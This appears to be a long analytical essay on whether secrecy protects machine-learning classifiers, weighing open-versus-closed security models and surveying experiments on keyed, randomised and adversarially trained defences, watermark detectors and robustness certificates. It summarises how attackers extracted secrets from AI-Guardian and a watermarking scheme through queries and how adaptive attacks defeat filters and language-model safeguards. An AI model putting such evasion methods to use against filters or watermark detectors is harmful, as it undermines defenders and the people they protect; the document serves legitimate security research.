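Park and Park estimated the threshold for one open and one closed system of equal value, assuming a fifth of the searchers were bad. When good searchers were on average half as motivated as bad ones, 6 to 28 searchers were enough, depending on the cost and on how much skill mattered. When they were only 5% less motivated on average, the estimates ranged from 15 to 4,303. These are upper bounds, and the true thresholds are probably lower. A popular operating system easily attracts that many people, but a single company's spam filter may not attract even six who would report what they found.

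The third condition is delicate. If examining even an open system takes everyone some effort, only a limited number of people will do it, however large the population. As the population grows, only the most motivated people examine anything, and the share of bad searchers approaches the same limit in open and closed systems. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer for realistic numbers of searchers, but their argument for this is only informal.

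### When openness helps both sides equally

The security engineer Ross Anderson reached a more neutral conclusion in 2002. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, started from a finding about software reliability. Testers find the obvious bugs first and the obscure ones much later, so after $t$ hours of testing and fixing, the rate at which new failures turn up is roughly

$$\frac{K}{t}$$

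where $K$ depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that closing the system makes each bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. An attacker then succeeds $\lambda$ times less often, which brings the rate down to $K/(\lambda t)$. But if the testers worked under the same handicap, their $t$ hours were worth only $t/\lambda$, and the attacker's rate goes back up to $K/t$. The two effects cancel exactly.

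*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version by Anderson, spells out the assumptions: there are many independent bugs, people find them at random, and the owner fixes each one immediately. Anderson wanted the theorem to draw attention to whatever breaks the symmetry in a particular case, not to show that real systems are equally secure whether open or closed.

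For the spam company, one such thing is that its own engineers always have the list. Say they test for $T_{\text{in}}$ hours and outsiders who report what they find test for $T_{\text{out}}$ hours. Secrecy slows only the outsiders and the attackers, so extending Anderson's formula gives an attacker's success rate of

$$\frac{K}{T_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}}}\ \text{ if open,}\qquad \frac{K}{\lambda T_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}}}\ \text{ if closed.}$$

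Anderson cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With $\lambda=5$, 10,000 hours of inside testing and 90,000 hours of outside testing, secrecy lowers the rate at which the attacker finds flaws by 29%. With no outside testing, it lowers the rate by 80%.

That assumes secrecy does not deter outsiders, but Park and Park say it does. In this example, openness is safer only if closing the system would prevent more than 40,000 hours of outside testing, four times what the engineers do. Anderson thought outsiders soon do most of the testing of mass-market software, because a product may have tens of thousands of trial users. Spam filters also have many users, but few of them try out encodings and report the results.

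Some of the asymmetries Anderson lists hurt defenders no matter what they publish. If a system has a million bugs that would each take a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, which are unlikely to include the one the attacker found. Image classifiers may well have the same problem. No plausible number of volunteers could report every pattern of random lines that fooled the digit classifier Gilmer and colleagues tested.

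Bugs can also be related to one another. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with processors whose design few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The long period without published attacks had shown only that nobody was looking for them. Tricks for evading a filter are also related, so a spammer who gets one encoding past the filter will presumably try others.

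### Who else has to fix the flaw

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source advocates assume it helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, and military planners assume the reverse. Disclosure can also help both sides substantially, as when companies share information about threats, or make little difference because the facts are already public.

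According to Swire, disclosure helps most when many separate parties have to defend themselves and nobody can inform them without also informing the attackers, or order them to act. An army knows who its soldiers are, so it can inform them privately and tell them what to do. A mail provider that runs its own filter is closer to the army, because its engineers can update the filter for every customer at once. Google's published typo list is closer to Swire's first case, because other people may have built RETVec into their own filters, which Google cannot retrain.

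Swire also thought that secrecy works best against a first attack. His example in a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the next one walks around it. The defender can keep digging new pits or use cameras that stay hidden even when they work. Most of a spam filter's defenses are like the pit, because spammers learn that a trick failed when their message is blocked.

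On a security mailing list, the researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary, so there is no such thing as a first attack on software. Swire replied that this isn't true of software running on someone else's machine (exchange in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Both points apply to classifiers, since anyone can test a downloaded model without limit, but a provider can count queries to a hosted one and close accounts.

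In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) object to relying on secrecy and to its side effects on how carefully people build and repair systems. (Sunoo Park is also an author of the game-theoretic paper.) But they accept that if an owner builds in the best available protections and then keeps the design private, attackers may find it harder to break, since they first have to work out what it is. They also mention security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

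### From software flaws to gaps in training

Park and Park treat a good searcher's discovery as a success and leave what happens next out of their model. This is reasonable for ordinary software, though companies do delay fixes. Anderson recalls giving one vendor nine months to fix a flaw, and its departments spent the time arguing about whose fault it was. A classifier's owner may also have no single line of code to correct. The owner retrains the classifier on examples of the reported trick, which may not help against other tricks.

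In the earlier model of 20 families of manipulation, the company had covered 15. If a researcher reports one of the other five, retraining leaves four gaps. This lowers the chance that a spammer without the list succeeds on a single try from 25% to 20%, but a spammer with the list still always succeeds. Publication brings its full benefit only if good searchers find all five gaps first. If they have an independent 80% chance of finding each gap first, they have a 33% chance of finding all five first.

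The researcher's report is still valuable because the engineers can generate thousands of training examples from its description of the gap. Without the report, the company would learn of the gap from spam that had already reached its customers, if it noticed at all.

The model also concerns the openness of a whole system, including its documentation and the owner's attitude to researchers, whereas the company is deciding only whether to hide one list. Anyone can test the filter by opening a mail account, so hiding the list adds little to the cost of examining the filter. In the first row of the table, even a cost of 0.01 sends every bad searcher to the closed system, but only because the model assumes that searchers calculate perfectly. A bad searcher there expects to earn about 7.5 either way and gains only 0.02 by choosing the closed system, which is too little to determine what real people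 do. The selection effect is therefore much less certain for a secret list than the theorem implies.

Equal skill is doubtful too, since an academic who has never sent spam may not think of half the reachable set.

AI is changing the supply of searchers. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that language models now find flaws about as well as almost any human researcher. Maintainers and attackers can both run these models, so the scarce resource is the work of deciding which reports are real. Park and Park expect AI to increase the number of searchers, but point to a growing backlog of unfixed flaws. The spam company's engineers could also have a model invent manipulations all day. They would then depend less on outsiders, which, in the extension of Anderson's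 formula, would increase the benefit of keeping the list secret.

Fast repair also matters more. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, leaving projects less time to release a fix. If a researcher publishes a gap in the company's filter, the company may have to retrain it within hours.

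The company could avoid some of this by showing the list only to researchers it trusts, promising not to sue them and paying for what they find. In Park and Park's model, good and bad searchers face the same cost to examine a closed system, but an invitation lowers the cost only for the good ones. If good searchers could examine the closed system free in the example with a cost of 4.8, they would be the first to find its flaw 75% of the time, and bad searchers would never find it first. The weakness of this approach is that the company has to recognise good searchers in advance, and anyone it invites can leak what they have seen.

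## Experiments with secret keys and secret transformations

Researchers can measure how much a defence depends on secrecy by attacking it once without knowledge of it and once with full knowledge, then comparing the robust accuracy. In the earlier example of a filter with imperfect training, 45 points of robust accuracy depended on keeping the list secret. Attacking the same system with no defence also helps, because a defence that adds no robustness will show no drop in robust accuracy when its design leaks.

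Most of these experiments hide a key or an image transformation rather than a list of manipulations. They are still the best evidence on whether defenders can keep a secret about a classifier from attackers, and whether secrecy is enough to protect it.

### The same defence with and without knowledge

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for an AI agent that shops online. The agent looks at a web page with five products and picks the one its user asked for. The attacker wants it to pick a particular wrong product and may change each pixel in that product's photo by up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels. People can see these changes but still recognise the product.

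The defences process the page before the agent sees it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and added noise masks it. A diffusion purifier adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, which ideally removes the attacker's changes too. In the table, an attacker who doesn't know the defence still knows which model the agent runs on. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent on 60 pages.

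| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Purifier with the same noise everywhere | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Purifier with extra noise where the agent looks | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Purifier with extra noise there and more elsewhere | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG compression and added noise lost most of their robust accuracy once the attacker knew about them, but JPEG had contributed very little even before that. One family of alterations made the undefended agent pick the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages, so it was right on at most 38%. With JPEG compression, it was right on 40%. An attacker can prepare for likely defences without being told about them. Lin and colleagues had designed these alterations to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, since websites routinely process images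 in these ways.

Another of their experiments tested a defence with an unusual setting. The agent answered questions about text in photographs, which the defence compressed at JPEG quality 20, a very low setting. Robust accuracy was 66.9% against alterations prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, but fell to 57.1% when the attacker also prepared for qualities down to 10. When the defence used quality 50, the same change made a difference of only 0.8 points. The attacker removed the unusual setting's advantage of about ten points by preparing for a wider range, without learning the setting.

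The purifiers kept more of their protection. Knowing the defence gained the attacker only about eight points against the purifier with the most noise, compared with 30 against the one a row above it in the table. The extra noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. A defender who can accept that loss does better to add the noise and publish the design than to use the weaker purifier and rely on secrecy.

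With 60 pages, most of these figures could be off by about ten points in either direction. The informed attacker also used more computing time on each page, so some of the drop may be due to that extra computation rather than to the attacker's knowledge. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' scores against informed attackers as upper limits, because a better attack might lower them further.

### The record of adaptive attacks

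Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against an attacker that weak. They later regretted not saying this explicitly, and asked researchers to stop citing the paper to justify such tests.

Their objection is based on the repeated failure of earlier defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences worked mainly by obscuring the gradient, which tells an attacker how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's loss. The harmful alterations still existed, and attackers who knew how the gradient had been obscured could find them by other means. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences with attacks tailored to each one. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022),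 in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, summarise the two papers as showing that several defences based on transforming the input offer little or no robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from October 2025, found that most of the language-model safeguards it tested also failed once attackers adapted to them.

Rusu and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a classifier robust. One is to train it so that small alterations don't change its answer, which is what adversarial training attempts. The other is to let harmful alterations exist but make finding them take too much computation. Ciphers work in the second way, since a correct key always exists but the enemy doesn't have enough computing power to find it. Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that robust learning could rest on the same kind of difficulty, but nobody had built such a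 classifier for a problem like recognising images. Most of the defences that adaptive attacks broke had made the search harder only for attackers using standard tools.

### A secret key in front of the classifier

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, tried to give a classifier a proper key. The key determines how the pixels are shuffled, and every image is shuffled the same way before it reaches the network, both in training and in use. The attacker may know the method, have the training data and see the classifier's answer to any image, but doesn't know the key. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can be shuffled in far too many ways for anyone to try them all.

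Taran and colleagues claimed only grey-box security. They argued that no algorithm can be secure against someone who knows everything about it, including its secrets, so white-box attacks have little practical relevance. They conceded that an attacker who could see the shuffled image would easily work out the key. The defence therefore relies on a protected server or chip to hide the shuffled image. They also wanted every classifier to have its own key, so a maker of self-driving cars would have to train a separate network for each car.

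On the digits, the attacks by Taran and colleagues raised an ordinary classifier's error rate from about 1% to between 92 and 100%. The keyed classifier's error rate under the same attacks was between 9 and 18%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the error rate under attack was between 61 and 100% for the ordinary classifier and between 12 and 28% for the keyed one. However, Taran and colleagues had prepared the altered images on the ordinary classifier. Their results show that attacks designed for one network work badly on another that sees scrambled pixels, but they did not test an attacker who had planned for the scrambling.

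#### Keys for larger images

Shuffling a whole image destroys the shapes that a network uses to recognise things. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) reports that this reduced accuracy to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, even without any attack. AprilPyone and Kiya instead divided each image into small blocks, usually four pixels by four, and used the key to change every block in the same way. One version shuffled the values within a block, another inverted half of them, and a third encrypted half of them.

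The version with encryption classified 92.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 91.5% under attack. A conventional adversarially trained network got 46.4% right under the same attack. The attacker knew the algorithm and the network's weights, but did not have the key or any outputs computed with it. AprilPyone and Kiya argued that their key met the two conditions Carlini and colleagues had set, because the owner could replace it by retraining and nobody could extract it from the model. They also tried several adaptive attacks, including attempts to guess the key.

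Another of their results should have worried them, because the number of possible keys was evidently a poor guide to how much protection they gave. In the version that inverts values, the key consists of 48 choices if the blocks are four pixels wide and 768 if they are 16 pixels wide, so wider blocks allow vastly more keys. Yet their main white-box attack, which used the wrong key in both cases, succeeded 5% of the time with the narrow blocks and 99% of the time with the wide ones.

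Two years later, Rusu and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of the pixel-shuffling version to 0% without learning the key. The attacker had the model's weights, which were enough to get around the keyed step. Under one of the two limits on pixel changes that they tested, the other attacks they tried left robust accuracy at 69%, so a researcher who ran only those attacks would have thought the defence sound.

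#### A key that partly held

Rusu and colleagues then tested a keyed defence of their own. For each picture, it trains a very small network to predict the colour at every position, and passes its internal values to the classifier in place of the colours. A 64-bit key sets the small network's starting point and the order of its training. With the right key, the classifier was right on 93% of unaltered pictures. Across 100,000 random keys, its accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best key reached 57%.

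The defence looked strong in early tests, where attacks prepared on an ordinary undefended network left robust accuracy at 82% when each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 levels. Combining attacks from 23 different surrogate models reduced accuracy to 37%, and an attack designed for keyed defences reduced it to 35%. Under a limit on the total change to a picture, it stayed at 61%. Rusu and colleagues claimed only that the defence hindered most standard attacks and some adaptive ones, not that the classifier was robust.

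The key appears to provide all of this protection. Replacing the keyed step with a learned substitute made the classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures but left it with a robust accuracy of 0%. The network itself had learned no resistance to alterations, so a leaked key would probably leave its owner with very little protection, a risk that adversarial training avoids because it doesn't rely on a key.

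In their test, Rusu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has stolen the weights but can't see the classifier's answers to chosen pictures, since computing an answer requires the key. That might describe an attacker with a stolen copy of a spam filter, but not one attacking a filter that anyone, including spammers, can test by sending mail to their own account.

#### Keys that limit the damage

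A key can be useful even if someone eventually gets past it. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes building keys into neural networks so that an image that fools one network won't fool another with a different key. The keys are meant to stop attackers from reusing an attack with little effort. Without them, someone who finds an alteration that works on one security camera can use it on every camera of that model.

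The paper proposes fewer keys than Taran and colleagues do. It describes a separate key for each device as impractical when devices sell for a few dollars, and suggests that a manufacturer train several dozen families of device instead, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards did. With 30 equally common families, an attack on one would reach about 3% of devices. A mail provider could in principle divide its customers among different filters in the same way, but each filter would need to catch spam about equally well. Otherwise, the customers with the weakest filter would get more spam for the sake of everyone else's protection.

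### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, a keyed defence, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Its designers published a base model but kept an image transformation and a reordering of the class labels secret on their server. They argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to obtain these secrets, and reported a robust accuracy of 98%.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered the defense's secrets without breaking into the server. He trained sets of 100 test models with different secrets and recovered the secrets every time. Robust accuracy on the official models fell from the claimed 98% to 8%, and the designers acknowledged that the attack worked. For MNIST-sized images, the attack needed fewer than 800 queries to the protected model. OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote all the code under his direction.

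This is close to the example of a bad secret that Carlini and colleagues had given four years earlier, a fixed vector added to every output. AI-Guardian applied the same secret to every image and returned detailed scores, so people could learn something about the secret from each answer. Hiding it on a server prevented them from reading it directly but not from inferring it. Because the network was trained for one particular transformation, replacing the secret would have meant retraining the network.

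Carlini had picked this defence partly because he thought it was obviously insecure. The original paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even if the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. That is hard to believe, because the classifier would have to recognise objects almost entirely from the edges of the picture. A result like that usually means somebody ran the attack incorrectly.

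### Random transformations

A fixed transformation offers little protection if anyone can reconstruct it. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, found this in a related problem, where the attacker measures a chip's power consumption to infer what kind of image it is processing. As a countermeasure, they replaced each pixel value with another according to a fixed rule. An attacker who retrained on images changed by the same rule largely defeated this defence, and the rule harmed the legitimate classifier more than the attacker's. They concluded that a robust defence would need transformations that are random or depend on the image.

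The best-known random defence for classifiers is the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019. As *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it, BaRT has ten groups of transformations, including compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes. For each image, it randomly chooses which ones to apply, in what order and how strongly. The designers tested it on ImageNet against attacks that included one intended for random defences, and it seemed to do very well.

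BaRT follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Anyone may know the transformations and their probabilities. The only secret is the new random draw for each image, and Carlini and colleagues accept that kind of secret.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the original evaluation of BaRT used an ineffective attack and so probably overestimated the defence's robustness. They then tried to build the strongest defence of this type they could, selecting the transformations carefully and tuning their settings automatically. It was still not robust on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

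A secret draw is useful only if different draws require different attacks. Suppose a defence picks one of ten transformations at random, and an alteration works against nine of them. The attacker succeeds 90% of the time, even if the draw stays secret. By the minimax argument for random choice, an attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities of an optimal policy, but that policy may still perform badly if the defender has only poor options to choose from.

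*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* counts BaRT among the few defences that have kept some robustness against attacks tailored to them, and cites a robust accuracy of 29% on CIFAR-10. This is compatible with Sitawarin and colleagues' findings, because 29% is far above zero but still poor. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 46% on the same dataset in 2017, though against different attacks.

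Sitawarin and colleagues also adversarially trained the randomised classifier with their own stronger attack. This greatly improved its robustness, so adversarial training was still necessary with the random draws.

### Detectors that people can query

Watermarking lets us clearly compare a permanent secret with one that changes. Some image generators hide a watermark in their pictures so that a detector can identify the pictures as AI-made. Anyone who wants to pass such a picture off as a photograph has to alter it slightly until the detector misses the watermark, much as a spammer alters a message to get past a filter.

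One watermarking scheme used a secret matrix, the same for every picture, to hide the detector's boundary between watermarked and unwatermarked pictures. Its designers proved that an attacker who has only a collection of watermarked pictures can't do better than adding random noise. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, considered an attacker who can also query the detector. They point out that Google already lets the public check pictures for its SynthID watermark and has announced an interface that would allow bulk checks.

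With that access, they recovered the matrix. Their reconstructions scored between 0.87 and 0.999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random guess scores about 0.01. They also designed a new scheme that combines a permanent secret with a fresh transformation for each picture. The detector reconstructs the fresh transformation from a random number, which the permanent secret conceals. The same attack on this scheme never scored above 0.01.

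Surviving the attack that broke a scheme's predecessor would be weak evidence of security by itself, but Lee and Chang also have a proof. They show that if some standard cryptographic components are secure, an attacker who submits all queries in one batch can do no better than adding random noise about 1.4 times as strong as the permitted alteration. They claim no such guarantee against an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers, and they think this attacker could probably recover the permanent secret too, given enough queries.

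Lee and Chang used about 268 million queries to break the original scheme for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, which took 23 hours on five graphics processors. If a public detector allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need 268,000 accounts to make that many queries in one day. But the attacker would only have to do this once, because the same matrix protects every picture, and removing each watermark afterward is easy. AI-Guardian's secret took fewer than 800 queries to extract, so a query limit that would be useless for AI-Guardian might be enough to protect the watermarking scheme.

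#### A detector with secret bits

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for altered images that uses secret bits. The detector turns each pixel value into a whole number, then rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit for that value. It then compares the rounded image with the classifier's usual internal representation, on the theory that an alteration affects the two differently.

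Against attackers who ignored the detector, it was right about 95 to 98% of the time for 12 of 13 kinds of attack, and 86% for the other, a blurring attack. Against attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits, it was right 84 to 90% of the time, so knowledge of the design lowered its accuracy by roughly ten points. The main results don't include an attacker who also knows the bits, so they don't show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on keeping the bits secret.

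The bits may matter little. At a resolution that Kaul and colleagues use as an example, rounding up to the neighbouring prime instead of down changes a pixel by less than one of its 255 brightness levels. An attacker who guessed every bit wrong would still have nearly the right picture. If so, most of the detector's accuracy comes from the comparison itself, and its owner could publish the bits without losing much. Testing the detector with the bits revealed would settle this.

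### Why some secrets held and others did not

AI-Guardian's transformation and the original watermarking matrix both failed because they stayed fixed while attackers collected answers that depended on them, so every query added to what the attackers knew. The redesigned watermark avoids this, at least for batched queries, by using a fresh transformation for each picture, so what an attacker learns about one transformation doesn't apply to the next.

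Attackers got past the other two defences without extracting the secret, because they didn't need it. Nobody recovered the key for shuffling blocks of pixels, and nobody could have known BaRT's draws in advance. Carlini and colleagues' two conditions therefore aren't sufficient. An attack that works under one value of the secret must also mostly fail under another. Rusu and colleagues' own defence came closer to meeting this condition than block shuffling did, and it kept 35% robust accuracy, while block shuffling kept none.

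The spam company's list does badly by this standard because it stays the same for months, the filter's verdicts depend on it, and a spammer who finds one gap doesn't need the rest. Choosing at random among several filters would be better, provided they fail on different messages.

The secrets that have held up so far have been tested less than those that failed. Lee and Chang's scheme and the detector of Kaul and colleagues both date from October 2026, so outsiders have had barely two months to attack them. AprilPyone and Kiya's shuffled blocks looked nearly perfect for two years before they failed.

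## Experiments with manipulations outside the trained set

A secret list of manipulations is worth stealing only if manipulations outside it work better than those on it. The earlier example of an imperfect filter used invented figures for this difference, but researchers have measured it, mostly for images, by training a classifier on one kind of manipulation and attacking it with another. They usually give the attacker the classifier's weights too, so the results show how much better unlisted manipulations work, but not how long an attacker without inside knowledge would take to find an effective one.

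### Why protection may not carry over

A classifier relies on many clues, and different manipulations damage different clues. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows this with an artificial task.

Suppose each input has one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is either 1 or −1 and points to the correct label 95% of the time. Each weak clue leans towards the correct label by only 0.02 on average and has a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless alone. But their sum leans towards the correct label by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

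If an attacker can shift every clue by up to 0.04, the sum can move by 400, which leaves its sign right only about 2% of the time, while the strong clue hardly changes. Another attacker can make changes that add up to 2, divided among the clues in any way. Applying the full amount to the strong clue turns a 1 into a −1, but the same amount would hardly affect the sum. A classifier that uses only the strong clue therefore withstands the small shifts but always fails against the concentrated change, while one that uses only the sum has the opposite problem.

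Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do well against both attackers on this task. Any classifier's error rate, averaged across the two, is at least 50%, which it could achieve by giving every input the same label. They caution that real data are much more complicated, so the theorem doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. It does suggest why a spam filter might have trouble resisting both typos and paraphrasing. A drug's name is a strong clue that a message is spam, but a typo can remove it. A filter that learns to rely on the general wording instead becomes easier to evade by paraphrasing.

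### Training on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 against three kinds of change:

- **Faint noise:** every colour value in the picture can change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels.
- **Concentrated changes:** the changes can total 2,000 levels, enough to take about eight colour values from one extreme to the other.
- **Rotation:** the attacker can turn the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

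The table gives robust accuracy in per cent when the attacker can choose between two of these manipulations. An attacker who doesn't know the trained set might choose one at random. The best-informed attacker uses whichever manipulation works on each picture.

| Attacker's options | Classifier trained on | Coin toss | Best choice for each picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or concentrated changes | Noise | 44.9 | 16.4 | 28.5 |
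| Noise or concentrated changes | Concentrated changes | 60.0 | 53.1 | 6.9 |
| Noise or concentrated changes | Both | 64.1 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Noise or rotation | Noise | 40.0 | 8.7 | 31.3 |
| Noise or rotation | Rotation | 41.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Noise or rotation | Both | 72.4 | 65.7 | 6.7 |

The last column is an upper limit on what the coin-tossing attacker would gain on a single attempt by learning the trained set, because the best-informed attacker also knows how the classifier will respond to each picture. Secrecy could help a defender a lot if they have trained on only one kind of change, but that defender would do better to train on both and publish the fact. With noise and rotation, for example, the classifier trained on both keeps 65.7% robust accuracy against the best-informed attacker, while the classifiers trained on only one keep 40.0% and 41.3% against the coin-tossing attacker.

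Only a defender who knows about both kinds of change can train on both, and doing so has drawbacks. The classifier trained on noise alone had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against noise, and the one trained on concentrated changes alone had 66.2% against those. A single classifier that matched both of these results could have reached 66.2% against the best-informed attacker, but the one trained on both reached only 61.1%. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

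Results were worse on MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against three kinds of pixel change, each with its own limit. Networks trained against a single kind withstood it well, but the network trained against all three had a robust accuracy of only about 50%. It had partly learned to hide the gradient from the attacks used in training instead of resisting them, so attacks that don't use gradients succeeded. A defender's list can therefore include manipulations that the classifier doesn't withstand.

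An attacker can also combine manipulations on the defender's list. When Tramèr and Boneh applied a weaker rotation and weaker noise to the same picture, the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. An attacker could think of combining manipulations without seeing the list. For example, a spammer could add a few typos to a paraphrase, and a filter trained on typos and paraphrases separately might miss it.

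### Attacks the defender did not foresee

Training harder against one manipulation can make a classifier more vulnerable to others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. One type warped the picture as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. Training against strong warping generally improved accuracy on strongly warped images but reduced it against the other four types of attack.

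In a larger study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers and tested them on attacks that included artificial snow and fog. A score of 100 meant that a classifier matched the best accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack could achieve. As they increased the strength of the faint noise used in training, the score against that noise rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score on six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A defender who tested only against the trained set would have thought the classifier was improving.

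Training on changes limited in overall size, rather than per pixel, worked better and gave an unseen-attack score of 50.7. Training on both kinds of change took twice as much computing and raised the score only to 50.9. Adding manipulations to the training set doesn't necessarily help much against those left out, especially if the ones in the set resemble each other.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the test in a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They built 19 attacks and scored classifiers on eight of them, including snow, wood-grain patterns and coloured polygons. The attacker had full access to the classifier, and the defender could not train on the attacks. The table gives the robust accuracy of some of the classifiers on ImageNet, in per cent. ResNet-50 is an older, widely used network, and the other two are more recent.

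| Classifier | Faint noise | Average of eight unseen attacks | Most damaging of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on faint noise | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on changes of limited overall size | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, trained on faint noise | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training carried over to unseen attacks, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%. But an attacker who picked one of the eight attacks at random would still make the ResNet-50 trained on faint noise err 90% of the time, compared with about 46% on unaltered pictures. An attacker who knew which attack was most damaging would raise the error rate to 99%. Secrecy can't help a defender much here, but it could matter more for ViT-base, where the same knowledge would raise the error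 rate from 74% to 92%.

DINOv2 had the best average, 27.7%, because of its large-scale pretraining on images. On CIFAR-10, combining adversarial training with a method that mixes other images into the training pictures raised the average against unseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%. Both results suggest a defender can get some protection against unknown manipulations without guessing what they are.

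More recent work has improved average robustness more than worst-case robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. The survey ranks this as the field's most important research gap, even though average robustness to several attacks is improving. If only the average improves, knowing a model's weakest point becomes more valuable, because an attacker who has to guess which manipulation to use faces something like the average robustness, while one who knows the weakest point can exploit it.

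Some researchers now expect the list of attacks to keep growing. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to adapt a trained classifier to new attacks as they appear. *Auto-ART* reports that this work covers more than 100 combinations of attacks, but still lists continual robustness as an open problem.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

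A certificate offers more than a test result. It proves that no change within a stated distance of an input will alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common way to produce one, called randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large margin, a small change to the original can't overturn the vote. The certified distance is

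$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate of the leading answer's share of the vote, and $p_2$ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $r$ is 0.64.

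Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker could change one colour value by up to 0.64, or 163 of 255 brightness levels, without affecting the answer. But a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 colour values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers changes of up to $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or less than half a brightness level each. Faint noise of four levels is far outside the certificate's range, as are most rotations, which can change many pixels a lot while leaving the picture easy to recognise.

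A certificate must specify the changes it covers, because "no change within 0.64 will alter the answer" means nothing without the number and the distance measure. A defender who wants customers to rely on a certificate therefore can't hide the certified set. Disclosure does the defender little harm, since the proof holds even if the attacker knows the set, the weights and the method, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The attacker learns only that any successful change must lie outside the set.

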